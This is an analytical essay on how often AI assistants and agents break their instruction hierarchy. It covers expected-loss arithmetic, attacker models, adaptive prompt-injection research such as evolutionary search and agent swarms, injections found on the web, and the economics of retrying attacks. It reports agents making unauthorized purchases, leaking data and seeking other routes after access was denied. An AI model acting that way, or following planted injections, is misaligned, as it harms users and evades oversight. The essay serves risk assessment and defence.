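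When a model broke a topic ban, it gave the user only part of what they wanted in about three cases out of five.

The benchmark has no category for tone, and it would be hard to write a good one. A developer who asks for cheerfulness probably doesn't want it when a customer is returning a present because the person it was for has died. A bot that drops the cheerful tone then has arguably broken its instructions, but the shop should be glad it did. The ban on naming rivals has similar gaps. If a customer asks whether a charger fits another company's laptop, a useful answer may have to name the laptop. Some of the shop's 100 monthly failures would be replies the owner would have approved.

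The incidents that reach the news are of a different kind. HotHardware's *Airline Ordered To Pay Passenger Attending Funeral After Chatbot Lies About Fare* mentions in passing a well-known case of a chatbot selling Chevrolet Tahoes for $1, which resembles the example in OpenAI's Model Spec where a customer tries to buy a car for $1. Nobody asks for a $1 SUV by accident, so this was a prank. Pranksters choose their words to make the bot fail, so the shop's multiplication can't predict how often they will succeed. That matters little for a bot that can only write text, because it can't hand over a car.

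The same article, Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*, is mainly about an honest customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral. The bot wrongly suggested that customers could apply for the reduction after the flight. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

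This case probably wasn't a hierarchy failure, though people often cite it as a warning about unreliable AI. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that two instructions conflicted, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that the decision leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. The case is evidence about who pays for an accident. Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for the bot's mistakes because the bot was a separate entity, and lost.

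Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) explains that, to win, the customer had to show, among other things, reasonable reliance on what the bot had said. The tribunal accepted this because a customer has no reason to know that one part of an airline's website is accurate and another isn't. Someone who had coaxed a bot into offering a $1 car would have a much harder time meeting the same test, so an accident can cost a company more than a prank.

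A shop can include such claims in its average cost per failure. If one failure in 1,000 led to a payment of C$812, the expected cost of each failure would rise by about 81 Canadian cents, more than the 50 cents assumed earlier. The shop would then lose roughly C$80 more a month, a small sum for a business with 100,000 customer conversations.

### One mistake for every customer

The estimate of 80 to 120 failures a month assumed that each conversation fails or succeeds independently. But they all share the same developer message, so an error in it affects every conversation.

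Suppose a second shop has the same traffic and its model follows the developer's message perfectly, but the developer rewrites the message every month and gets it badly wrong one month in 20. All 2,000 conflicts end in failure in a bad month and none do in the other months, so this shop also averages 100 failures a month. If each failure costs 50 cents, the uneven timing hardly matters. If the error is a false statement about refunds, 2,000 customers may have the same claim against the shop at once.

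A small edit can have this effect. In one version of its tests, *IH-Benchmark* adds a scripted refusal to the system message, for the model to use whenever a user asks it to break the rule. Compared with the version that only strengthens the wording, this raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B from 70.6% to 82.0% and lowered that of DeepSeek V3.1 from 88.6% to 41.1%. Part of DeepSeek's drop may come from replies that kept the original rule but didn't use the script, which the test also counts as failures. Even so, a developer who moved a prompt from one model to the other could find that it works much less reliably.

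Errors of this kind are at least easy to find in advance. If a new prompt fails on half of conflicts, a tester who runs ten varied conversations will miss the problem less than once in 1,000 times. Detecting a random failure that occurs once in 1,000 conflicts takes thousands of trials. A shop can therefore tolerate a fairly high rate of scattered failures, provided it tests every prompt change and tries it on a small share of customers first.

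### Persona rules that protect people

Some rules that look like matters of brand also affect users' safety. A pharmacy might tell its chatbot to talk only about the products it sells, mainly to keep conversations short, but the same rule stops the bot from advising a parent on how much of a medicine to give a small child. The tolerable failure rate depends on what happens to the user when the rule fails, whatever the developer's reason for writing it.

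An average can badly understate the harm here. The expected loss per conflict equals the average failure rate multiplied by the average cost only if the two are unrelated. In general there is another term:

expected loss = average failure rate × average cost + covariance of failure rate and cost

The covariance is positive when the model fails more often in the conflicts where failure does more harm. Suppose that 99 conflicts in 100 concern tone or competitors, and that the model fails on 2% of them at a cost of $1 each. In the hundredth, a teenager asks about extreme dieting. The model fails there 20% of the time, and the owner very crudely values the harm from each failure at $10,000. The overall failure rate is 2.2%, and multiplying it by the average cost of failure across all conflicts gives a loss of about $2.20 per conflict, when the true loss is about $20.

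People in trouble may also return to the same subject many times without trying to subvert the model. If each conversation has an independent 5% chance of producing a harmful reply, someone who raises the subject in 20 conversations has a 64% chance of getting at least one. The 5% average across all users' conversations doesn't show this.

OpenAI trains rules of this kind into the model instead of leaving them to a developer's prompt. It trained GPT-6 Astra not to engage in romantic roleplay with users OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, and to apply stricter limits for them on subjects such as eating disorders, self-harm and age-restricted goods. Protections outside the model also limit what teenagers see and give parents some controls.

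Stricter adherence also matters much more here than in the shop, enough to justify a slightly duller style. When Guo and colleagues put a safety policy in the system message, the model they had trained behaved unsafely in 0.7% of difficult conversations, compared with 6.6% for the original GPT-5-Mini, and it remained about as helpful.

### Agents that cause harm without an attacker

An agent that misunderstands a request can move money by mistake, even with no attacker involved. OpenAI tested Astra in simulated workplaces with e-mail, messaging, sales and project-management software. Unlike the injection tests, these tests contained no planted instructions. They were difficult because requests were ambiguous, files were similar and permissions were complicated, but every task could be completed safely.

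OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the agent when to stop and get the user's approval. The policy is on by default for users. The figures are the share of cases with each outcome:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
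| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any of the unwanted outcomes tested | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Some of these failures are misreadings of an ambiguous request and involve no conflict between instructions. But an agent that buys something without the approval the policy requires has put its guess about what the user wants above a standing instruction. The policy is only text, and Astra follows it most of the time, as it does other text. The policy reduced failures much less for Astra than for Sol, and it didn't reduce data leaks from Astra at all.

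*GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement for business customers, reports 89% fewer unintended outcomes than Sol on the hardest business scenarios. The system card's figures work out to smaller reductions of 82% without the confirmation policy and about 62% with it. The two documents may describe different versions of the test. The 62% figure is more relevant to a company deciding whether to upgrade, because its agents would normally run with the policy on.

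Agents can also try to get around barriers. In a separate test, OpenAI put Astra in situations where the software had just denied it access or warned it not to proceed. Astra looked for another way to do the job in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI had switched off the outside controls that would have stopped many of the attempts.

OpenAI made these tasks difficult on purpose, so none of the percentages is a forecast for an ordinary office. To use the 4.3%, a company has to estimate how many of its own tasks are as difficult. Suppose its agents make 10,000 purchases a month, one in 1,000 is as confusing as OpenAI's tests, and the agents handle the rest correctly. At 4.3%, the company should expect about five unauthorized purchases a year. If the agents buy stationery at $200 an order, the company loses around $1,000 a year at most,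 and it can probably return the goods. If they buy machine parts at $200,000 an order, about $1 million a year is at risk. Averaging is the right method in both cases, since nobody is steering the agents towards the confusing purchases, but a company buying machine parts would be reckless to accept the same failure rate.

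## Who is attacking, and how much they want to succeed

The purchasing agent's average failure rate predicts the company's losses only as long as nobody steers the agent towards orders that confuse it. A fraudster posing as a supplier would do that. If one style of invoice gets a payment approved and a hundred others don't, the fraudster will keep sending the one that works.

How much the losses differ from the average depends on who the fraudster is. Security engineers describe a fraudster with an attacker model, which covers the attacker's goals, access, knowledge and resources, and what the attacker sees in response to an attack.

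### The parts of an attacker model

The value of an attacker's goal can depend on who the attacker is. A $50 refund is worth about $50 to anyone, but access to someone's mailbox may be worthless to a stranger and worth weeks of effort to a former partner in a custody dispute.

The channel is the part of the model's input that the attacker can write. A customer controls everything in the user's messages. Someone who e-mails the mailbox assistant controls one message among hundreds and can't control what the user asks the assistant to do with it. Someone who plants text on a web page also has to get an agent to visit the page.

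Attackers also differ in what they know. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can calculate how a change in the input would affect the output. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, which sometimes include the probabilities behind the model's words. The shop's customers see only the words, but anyone can have white-box access to a model whose developer has published the weights.

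Attackers also succeed more often when they know the defences, though keeping a defence secret sometimes protects less than a defender would hope. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON flags the call as the result of an injection. An automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with its design and code.

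Feedback is what the attacker learns from a failed attempt, and skill is the ability to turn that into a better one. Here is a rough sketch of four typical attackers:

| | Prankster | Refund cheat | Mass fraudster | Targeted intruder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | A funny screenshot | Up to $50 a time | Small sums from many victims | One company's code or one person's mail |
| Channel | The chat | The chat | Web pages, bulk e-mail | Something the target's agent is sure to read |
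| Knowledge | What the bot says in public | The refund rules, other customers' tips | Which assistants are popular | The target's software, staff and habits |
| Feedback | Every reply | Every reply, and the refund | Payments that arrive | Often silence |
| Skill | Usually low | Low, higher in organised groups | Moderate, with reused tools | High |

The refund cheat gains little from each success but sees every reply. The intruder has far more to gain but may learn nothing from a failed attack, and can compensate by practicing on a copy of the target first. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an automated attacker did this before attacking a live vending machine run by an AI.

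### From the average input to the best one found

An attacker chooses the input, and chooses it based on what works. The relevant figure is therefore the failure rate on the best input the attacker can find, rather than the average failure rate.

Let r(x) be the probability that the model fails on input x. In ordinary traffic, the failure rate is the average of r(x), weighted by how often each input turns up. If A is the set of inputs that an attacker is able to find, the failure rate under attack is:

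rate under attack = the largest r(x) for any x in A

Suppose there are 1,000 ways to word a dishonest refund request. The support bot always refuses 999 of them and grants the other one 90% of the time. A cheat who picks a wording at random succeeds 0.09% of the time, while one who knows which wording works succeeds 90% of the time. Even if the company measured the average success rate perfectly, that figure would understate the second cheat's success rate by a factor of 1,000.

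The premise that the attacker chooses the input is only partly true of indirect injection, because the user's request and the rest of the context are outside the attacker's control. Write r(x, c) for the failure rate when planted text x meets context c. A mass fraudster has to choose one text for every victim, and the best available result is:

the largest, over x, of the average of r(x, c) over contexts

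An intruder who can tailor the text to each victim does at least as well, and usually better:

the average, over contexts, of the largest r(x, c)

If users are split evenly between two assistants, each vulnerable only to a different text, a fraudster with a single text can reach half of the users, while an intruder who writes a new text for each target can reach all of them. Most research on adaptive attacks searches for a new text in each scenario, so it measures the intruder's success rate and overstates what one planted web page could do to a large and varied public.

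The assumption that attackers are guided by what works can also fail because they get no feedback, lack the skill to use it, or don't care enough to try. A prankster who pastes in a line from a forum is choosing from a very small set of attacks A, so the failure rate on well-known attacks is a fair guide. Which failure rate applies to a deployment therefore depends on how much better attackers can do by adapting and how many of them try.

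### How much adaptation helps an attacker

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations wrote *The Attacker Moves Second* in October 2025 because other researchers were mostly testing defences against fixed lists of old attacks. Their attacks all repeat one loop: propose text, try it on the defended model, score the result and use the score to propose something better. Depending on the defence, the proposals came from gradient calculations, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search, or people.

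Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The attack success rate was as low as 1% with a benchmark's fixed attacks, but the evolutionary search raised it above 95% for both defences. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Four other defences were detectors that screen text for injections. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth.

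These figures are for a very well-equipped attacker. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it would be. When they attacked the detectors, their search also received the detector's confidence score, which a real attacker would seldom see. But people with limited information and feedback did better than the automated search. In a competition the researchers ran, more than 500 participants together broke every scenario in a selected subset, while the search broke 69%. The researchers still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, which would include most pranks.

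Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, started from injections that other people had written. Most came from live web pages that a browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers tried them on seven agents in 1,024 tasks. If the original text failed, one language model worked out why and another rewrote it, for up to 64 attempts in all. The last two columns split the adapted attacks by whether the attacker wanted to change only the agent's answer or to make it change something, such as a file or a message:

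| Agent's model | Original text | Adapted text | Answer only | Changes something |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
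| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

Failure rates on the original injections poorly predict failure rates on the adapted ones. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate on the originals, a quarter of Sonnet 5's, but its rate on the adapted ones was more than twice Sonnet 5's. Kimi K2 looked nearly as safe as GPT-5.5 on the originals but was the easiest of the seven models to break with adapted injections.

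Part of the increase comes from making 64 attempts instead of one. If every attempt with the original text had a 0.49% chance against GPT-5.5, 64 independent attempts would succeed 27% of the time, and differences between tasks would only lower that. The search reached 65%, so most of the rise for GPT-5.5 must come from rewriting the text. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives 73%, above the 31% that the search reached, so its figures can't be used to separate the effect of rewriting from that of repetition.

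The shop chatbot can only answer, so the higher column (corrupted answers) applies to it, but a bad answer there does little harm. The mailbox assistant and the coding agent can also act, and Sonnet 5 failed a fifth as often on actions as on answers. An owner shouldn't count on this difference in general, since four of the seven models still took the attacker's action in more than 80% of cases. A corrupted answer can also be expensive if the user acts on it, for instance by paying an invoice the assistant called genuine.

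### Stronger attackers

In both of these studies, the attacker's ability was more or less fixed. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, varied it. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, set up eight teams of two AI agents. Each agent could test 20 candidate texts on the target, making 320 queries in total, and the agents shared notes and could see one another's best candidates. The figures are the percentage of 100 scenarios in which the target held out for the first 150 queries:

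| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17 | 13 | 11 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

A tester using only the three Flash models as attackers would have seen Argon resist every attack and might have declared the problem solved. When Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within the full 320. Google's recent models also fail on less than 1% of the attacks carried over from Gray Swan's competitions. The near-perfect scores and the 34% both measure how well Gemini models follow the instruction hierarchy, and they differ mostly because of how good an attacker the tester could find.

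Attackers can also improve by reusing strategies that have worked before. The agents normally began with a list of strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. When Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked a copy of itself, it broke 9% of scenarios without the list and 27% with it. Argon broke about two-thirds of the same scenarios with or without the list. But when Argon started with an empty list and added each new success, it broke 95%. A criminal group that recorded its successful attacks might improve in the same way.

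The experiment differs from a real attack in three ways. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that normally surround Gemini models. The attackers received a score for every attempt, with partial credit for near misses, which is much more informative than no response. Their goals were also harmless. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session and the attacker tries to make the agent record blood-pressure readings.

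The researchers chose harmless goals on purpose. A model that has accepted planted text as an instruction might still refuse to forward a password because it recognises theft, and a harmless goal removes that second line of defence. Recognising an attack and resisting it do seem to be different abilities. In about three quarters of the cases where a model in the *BrowseSafe++* tests followed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged that page as an attack when asked to classify it. Still, any refusal protects a mailbox owner, whatever the model's reason, so the 34% probably overstates how often Argon would help to steal mail. Kurakin and colleagues reply that an attacker can do harm through a series of steps that each look innocent.

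A smaller test came closer to a real deployment. The researchers attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's public service, with its defences on, in 80 scenarios from an established benchmark. They used a much weaker attacker, the open-weight model GLM-5.3, and a much smaller budget of 25 queries, but still succeeded in six scenarios (7.5%).

OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, specifically to attack other models. It played against a varied group of defending models and earned a reward when it made one fail, while the defenders earned theirs by resisting and finishing their tasks. OpenAI used about as much computing power on this as on some of its largest post-training runs. In the copy of the Gray Swan arena, GPT-Red scored 84% and human red-teamers scored 13%, on scenarios and goals that were absent from GPT-Red's training. Nine months earlier, people had beaten the automated search in *The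 Attacker Moves Second*. The two comparisons used different targets and people, so they don't measure a trend, but a test by human experts is no longer a safe substitute for the best attack available.

Defenders benefit from GPT-Red too. An early version found a new class of direct injection, with success rates against GPT-5.1 reaching 95% or more. After OpenAI trained later models on such attacks, the rate fell below 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's customers benefit from this training, and because the company keeps GPT-Red internal, criminals can't use it for now.

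### What real attackers have done so far

Most injections on the public web are crude, and many aren't criminal. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for nearly 4,000 telltale phrases, checked the matches, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. The sites' own operators had written four-fifths of them. With results from two other search services, the total was 15,387 injections. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation.

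The people who write these injections hardly adapt. Only 54 templates account for 95% of the injections. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, smaller models reading plain text followed the injections most often, at up to 8% of the time. When the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

Google reported a similar search in April 2026, which found pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business, and a few attempts at data theft that looked more like experiments. The search didn't find significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published the year before. Malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, from a low base.

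Some criminals are trying to make money from prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. In one, the attacker used a fake documentation page to tell coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The payment went to the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. Zscaler tried the page on an agent running 26 different models, and four of them paid. The other campaign used a fake site for a cryptocurrency service, with instructions for agents to treat it as authoritative. Two models rated the fake site as legitimate, but neither did when Zscaler also gave them the real site to compare.

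Criminals may be better organised than the quality of their text suggests. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several unrelated domains and took this as a sign of shared tools. But neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

This evidence is fairly good for pranksters and mass fraudsters but very weak for targeted intruders. The two large searches looked for familiar phrases, so both would have missed an injection written to avoid sounding like one. They also covered only public pages, so neither would have found an intruder who sent one well-written e-mail to one company's assistant.

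### Why most possible attacks never happen

Low criminal interest may still offer real protection. The security researcher Cormac Herley has argued for years that experts overestimate the danger to ordinary people because they imagine one determined attacker facing one victim. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (Herley, 2014) points out that this can't describe two billion internet users, since there aren't two billion attackers. Most people neglect most security advice and come to no harm. Herley thinks this is because nobody targets them, since attacking them wouldn't be profitable.

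Someone who attacks for money needs the average gain per attack to exceed the average cost, including failed attacks. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley give the example of a bank customer whose password is the name of their dog. An attacker who learned the name could get into the account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the few accounts it would open are worth, so the customer is safe in practice.

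Some attacks, which Herley calls scalable, avoid this problem because they cost almost the same however many people they reach. Spam is one, and the $3 licence key is another, since a single page can reach any number of agents. Scalable attacks are also conspicuous, which attracts defenders and rival criminals. Herley's 2010 paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that non-scalable attacks, which need work on each victim, are profitable only if a few people are worth much more than the rest and the attacker can tell who they are.

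Telling who they are is harder than it sounds. Suppose a fraction d of all people would make profitable victims, and the attacker needs a fraction T of attacks to pay off. The attacker looks for some visible sign of a good victim. Let tp be the share of good victims who show it and fp the share of everyone else who does. When d is small, the attacks pay only if:

tp / fp ≥ T / d

If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must succeed, the sign an attacker uses to choose victims has to be about 500 times as common among people worth attacking as among everyone else. Few signs are that informative. Even after decades of refinement in mammography, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common among women with breast cancer as among women without it.

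An attacker who gains access still has to turn it into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves need accomplices to pass the money on in a form that banks can't recall, and each accomplice can handle only one or two transfers. A network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

The argument implies that a 2% failure rate in the mailbox assistant can be harmless for years. Suppose an attacker needs two hours, worth $60, to study one person and write a convincing injection, and a successful theft brings in $500 on average. At a 2% failure rate, the expected gain is $10, so a rational attacker wouldn't try. The attack is profitable only if the failure rate is above 12%, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from a successful theft.

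Herley acknowledges that this reassurance has limits. It applies only to attackers who need to make a profit, and a former partner, a prankster or a hostile government doesn't. It also offers little to a company that is obviously a valuable target, such as a software firm that gives an agent access to its customers' data, because attackers can profit from singling it out.

### How AI makes more attacks worth the trouble

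The $60 is mostly the cost of a person's time. If a language model could do the same work for $1, the attack would be profitable at any failure rate above 0.2%. The assistant's failure rate would still be 2%, but that would now be ten times too high instead of six times better than necessary.

*LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) predicted this kind of change. It argues that attackers have had to choose between putting a lot of effort into a few rich victims and using a generic attack on millions. A language model can read each victim's files and adapt the attack, which makes it practical to do both. The model's mistakes hardly matter, because if they make an attack fail 10% of the time, it loses only about 10% of its value.

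They tested part of the idea on half a million e-mails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. A conventional scanning tool found about 300 passwords, and a language model found more than 600 with fewer false alarms. In 2025, the model cost between $60 and $100 to run, compared with $1.50 for the tool, but that is still less than 70 cents per employee. The model also found an affair between colleagues, which an attacker could use for blackmail. Such a search solves much of Herley's problem of finding the victims worth attacking, at least for an attacker who already has the data.

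In 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought that models would be little help to the most skilled intruders, because experts were still better at finding and exploiting serious weaknesses. That judgement now looks dated, as Gemini 4 Argon scores 87% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that models that are good at hacking are also good at prompt injection, but their evidence is thin because it covers only five attackers and depends mostly on Argon. GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 scored 32%, yet both succeeded against Argon in about 3% of scenarios.

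Those two are open-weight models, which criminals can run without anyone's permission. Their low success rate against Argon suggests that a company with the newest model has some protection from the attacking models criminals can most easily get. That protection won't last if the company keeps the same model while attackers improve. Gemini 3.8 Flash, unchanged, held out in 73% of scenarios against an equally capable attacker but in only 34% against Argon.

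Criminals may not pay for the models they use. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by the security company Bitsight on an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums. The tool runs on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a commercial model, so someone else is billed. Google expects injection attacks to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because automation is making them cheaper and more capable agents are more valuable to hijack.

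Cheap AI does least to weaken Herley's point about the difficulty of turning a successful attack into money. A model can write a thousand tailored injections, but it can't stop a bank from reversing a transfer, and each $50 refund is still worth only $50. However, an owner can lose this protection if the agent is able to make payments that can't be reversed. The agents that bought the $3 licence key paid in cryptocurrency, which no bank can recall, so the thief didn't need an accomplice.

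## What happens when an attacker can try again

If a thief's e-mail fails to hijack the mailbox assistant, the thief can send a different one. Even an assistant that resists 99.8% of malicious e-mails will probably be hijacked if the thief sends enough of them. Whether the thief would keep trying depends on how quickly the chance of success rises with more attempts and how much time and money each attempt takes.

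### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so a failure tells the attacker nothing about the next one. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. ASR at k, the probability that at least one of them works, is therefore:

ASR at k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

While k × p is small, ASR at k is close to k × p, so doubling the attempts roughly doubles the risk. After that, ASR rises more slowly as it approaches 100%. An attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 0.69/p attempts, which is about 15 attempts if p is 4.7% and about 350 if p is 0.2%.

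The formula can also be solved for the reliability an owner needs. To keep an attacker's chance of success over k attempts below A, p has to be below about A/k. For example, limiting an attacker with 200 attempts to a 1% chance of success requires a model that fails no more than once in 20,000 attempts. By the rule of three, demonstrating that reliability would take about 60,000 independent trials without a failure.

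### Why real curves rise more slowly

Gray Swan's tests give success rates for several numbers of attempts, so they can be compared with the formula. The last column shows what the formula predicts from the rate at one attempt:

| Model and test | At 1 attempt | Attempts (k) | Measured ASR at k | Predicted ASR at k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 test | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
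| Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 test | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, September 2026 | 0.4% | 15 | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The July figures, including those for OpenAI's Sol, come from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The September figures come from Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, after Gray Swan's benchmark had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Opus 5's rate at 15 attempts more than doubled between the two cards, so rows can be compared only within the same month.

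The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes the Opus 4.5 rates only as results for strong prompt injections. Anthropic's card for that model has two charts, one for indirect injection alone and one that adds direct injection and jailbreaks. The rates probably come from the second chart, because Anthropic later corrected some grading errors and reported that indirect injection had a success rate of only 16.5% within 100 attempts. The 16.5% figure is therefore the relevant one for a mailbox assistant, while 63% is closer to the risk for a support bot that customers can attack directly.

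In every row, the measured rate is lower than the predicted one. Rounding could explain the gap for Fable 5.1, since a published 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, but it can't explain the gaps for Opus 4.5 or Sol. The formula fails there because it assumes that every scenario is equally hard. If scenario i has its own success rate pᵢ, the correct formula is an average over scenarios:

ASR at k = average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

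If attacks work 47% of the time in one scenario and never in nine others, the average success rate is 4.7%, the same as for Opus 4.5. An attacker who gets ten attempts at each scenario will almost certainly break the first and none of the others, so ASR at 10 is 10%. The simple formula predicts 38% because it treats the successes as spread evenly across all ten scenarios. For any average, uneven difficulty lowers ASR at every k above 1.

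A slightly less extreme split reproduces the Opus 4.5 results almost exactly. If attacks had a 7.5% chance of success per attempt in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the rest, ASR would be 4.7% at one attempt, 34% at ten and 63% at 100. Real scenarios surely vary more in difficulty than this, and three data points can't rule out other splits, but it is probably true that easy scenarios fall early and later attempts are mostly made on hard ones.

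The hard scenarios may still be breakable, though. If each attempt on them had a 0.05% chance of working, 100 attempts would add less than two percentage points to the total success rate, too little to notice in the results. An attacker with 5,000 attempts would break 92% of the hard scenarios. A curve that has nearly flattened by 100 attempts therefore doesn't give an upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who can make many more.

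Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 show that the difficulty of an attack depends partly on what the model is doing. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the model was operating a computer through its screen, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in other tool use. The published 1.0% is an average of the three, and few owners run an agent on exactly that mix of tasks.

Uneven difficulty is also less reassuring when an agent does several kinds of work. If each kind has a 63% chance of being breakable, and the attacker can plant text in any of three, the chance that at least one is breakable is 95%, assuming their difficulties are unrelated. The coding agent reads documentation, bug reports and other people's code, so an attacker who finds one of these hard to exploit can switch to an easier one.

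All this applies to an attacker who works through a fixed list of attacks, as in the benchmark, without learning from failures. An adaptive attacker's success rate can rise from one attempt to the next and exceed what the simple formula predicts, as it did against GPT-5.5 in the *BrowseSafe++* tests.

### Two hundred attempts against Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Anthropic published results for up to 200 attempts per scenario against Claude Opus 4.6, using Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. These are the rates with extended thinking on:

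| Setting | At 1 attempt | At 200 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, no safeguards | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Computer use, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Computer use, with safeguards | 9.7% | 57.1% |

Most of the gap between 0% in coding and 78.6% in computer use seems to come from a stronger attacker, although VentureBeat presented the two results as the same attack in different environments. Anthropic used a stronger version of Shade for computer use because Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had already resisted every attack from the original. Against the original version, Opus 4.6 with extended thinking also scored 0% in computer use. With thinking off, it scored 7.14% at 200 attempts in computer use and 0% in coding, which suggests that computer use was somewhat easier to attack.

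After 200 attempts, the attacker had still not succeeded in about a fifth of the scenarios. If every scenario had been equally easy, an attacker with a 17.8% chance per attempt would almost certainly have succeeded within 30. Anthropic says the scenarios were simplified, the attacker had been optimised against Claude, and the model was certain to encounter the planted text, so rates in real deployments would probably be lower.

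### When another attempt is worth making

An attacker can usually afford 200 attempts only if they are cheap. Let V be what a success is worth to the attacker and c the cost of one attempt. A single attempt pays, on average, when:

p × V > c

This break-even condition also covers retries if p and c stay the same. An attacker who stops at the first success, or after k failures, makes an average of (ASR at k)/p attempts. The expected profit is therefore:

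profit = (ASR at k) × (V − c/p)

The bracket is positive exactly when p × V is greater than c, whatever the value of k. Retrying makes a profitable attack more profitable, but it can't make an attack profitable if each attempt loses money on average.

Retries can make an attack profitable when some of its cost is one-off. The thief in the earlier example spent $60 studying a mailbox owner and expected $500 from a successful theft. At a 2% success rate, a single attempt loses $50 on average. But suppose the thief only has to do the study once, and each new version of the e-mail costs another $1. With up to 50 attempts, the chance of success rises to 64%. The expected gain is then $318 and the attempts cost about $32 on average, so after the $60 study the thief comes out about $226 ahead. A strict enough limit on retries would have kept the theft unprofitable.

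When some cases are harder to attack than others, repeated failure gives attackers a reason to give up. Suppose attacks on the support bot succeed at the rates in the simplified Opus 4.5 curve, and a cheat wants a $50 refund. The first attempt has a 4.7% chance of working, so it is worth $2.35 on average. Each failure makes it more likely that this bot is one of the hard cases. After 20 failures, the next attempt has about a 2% chance of working, and after 50 it has a 0.25% chance.

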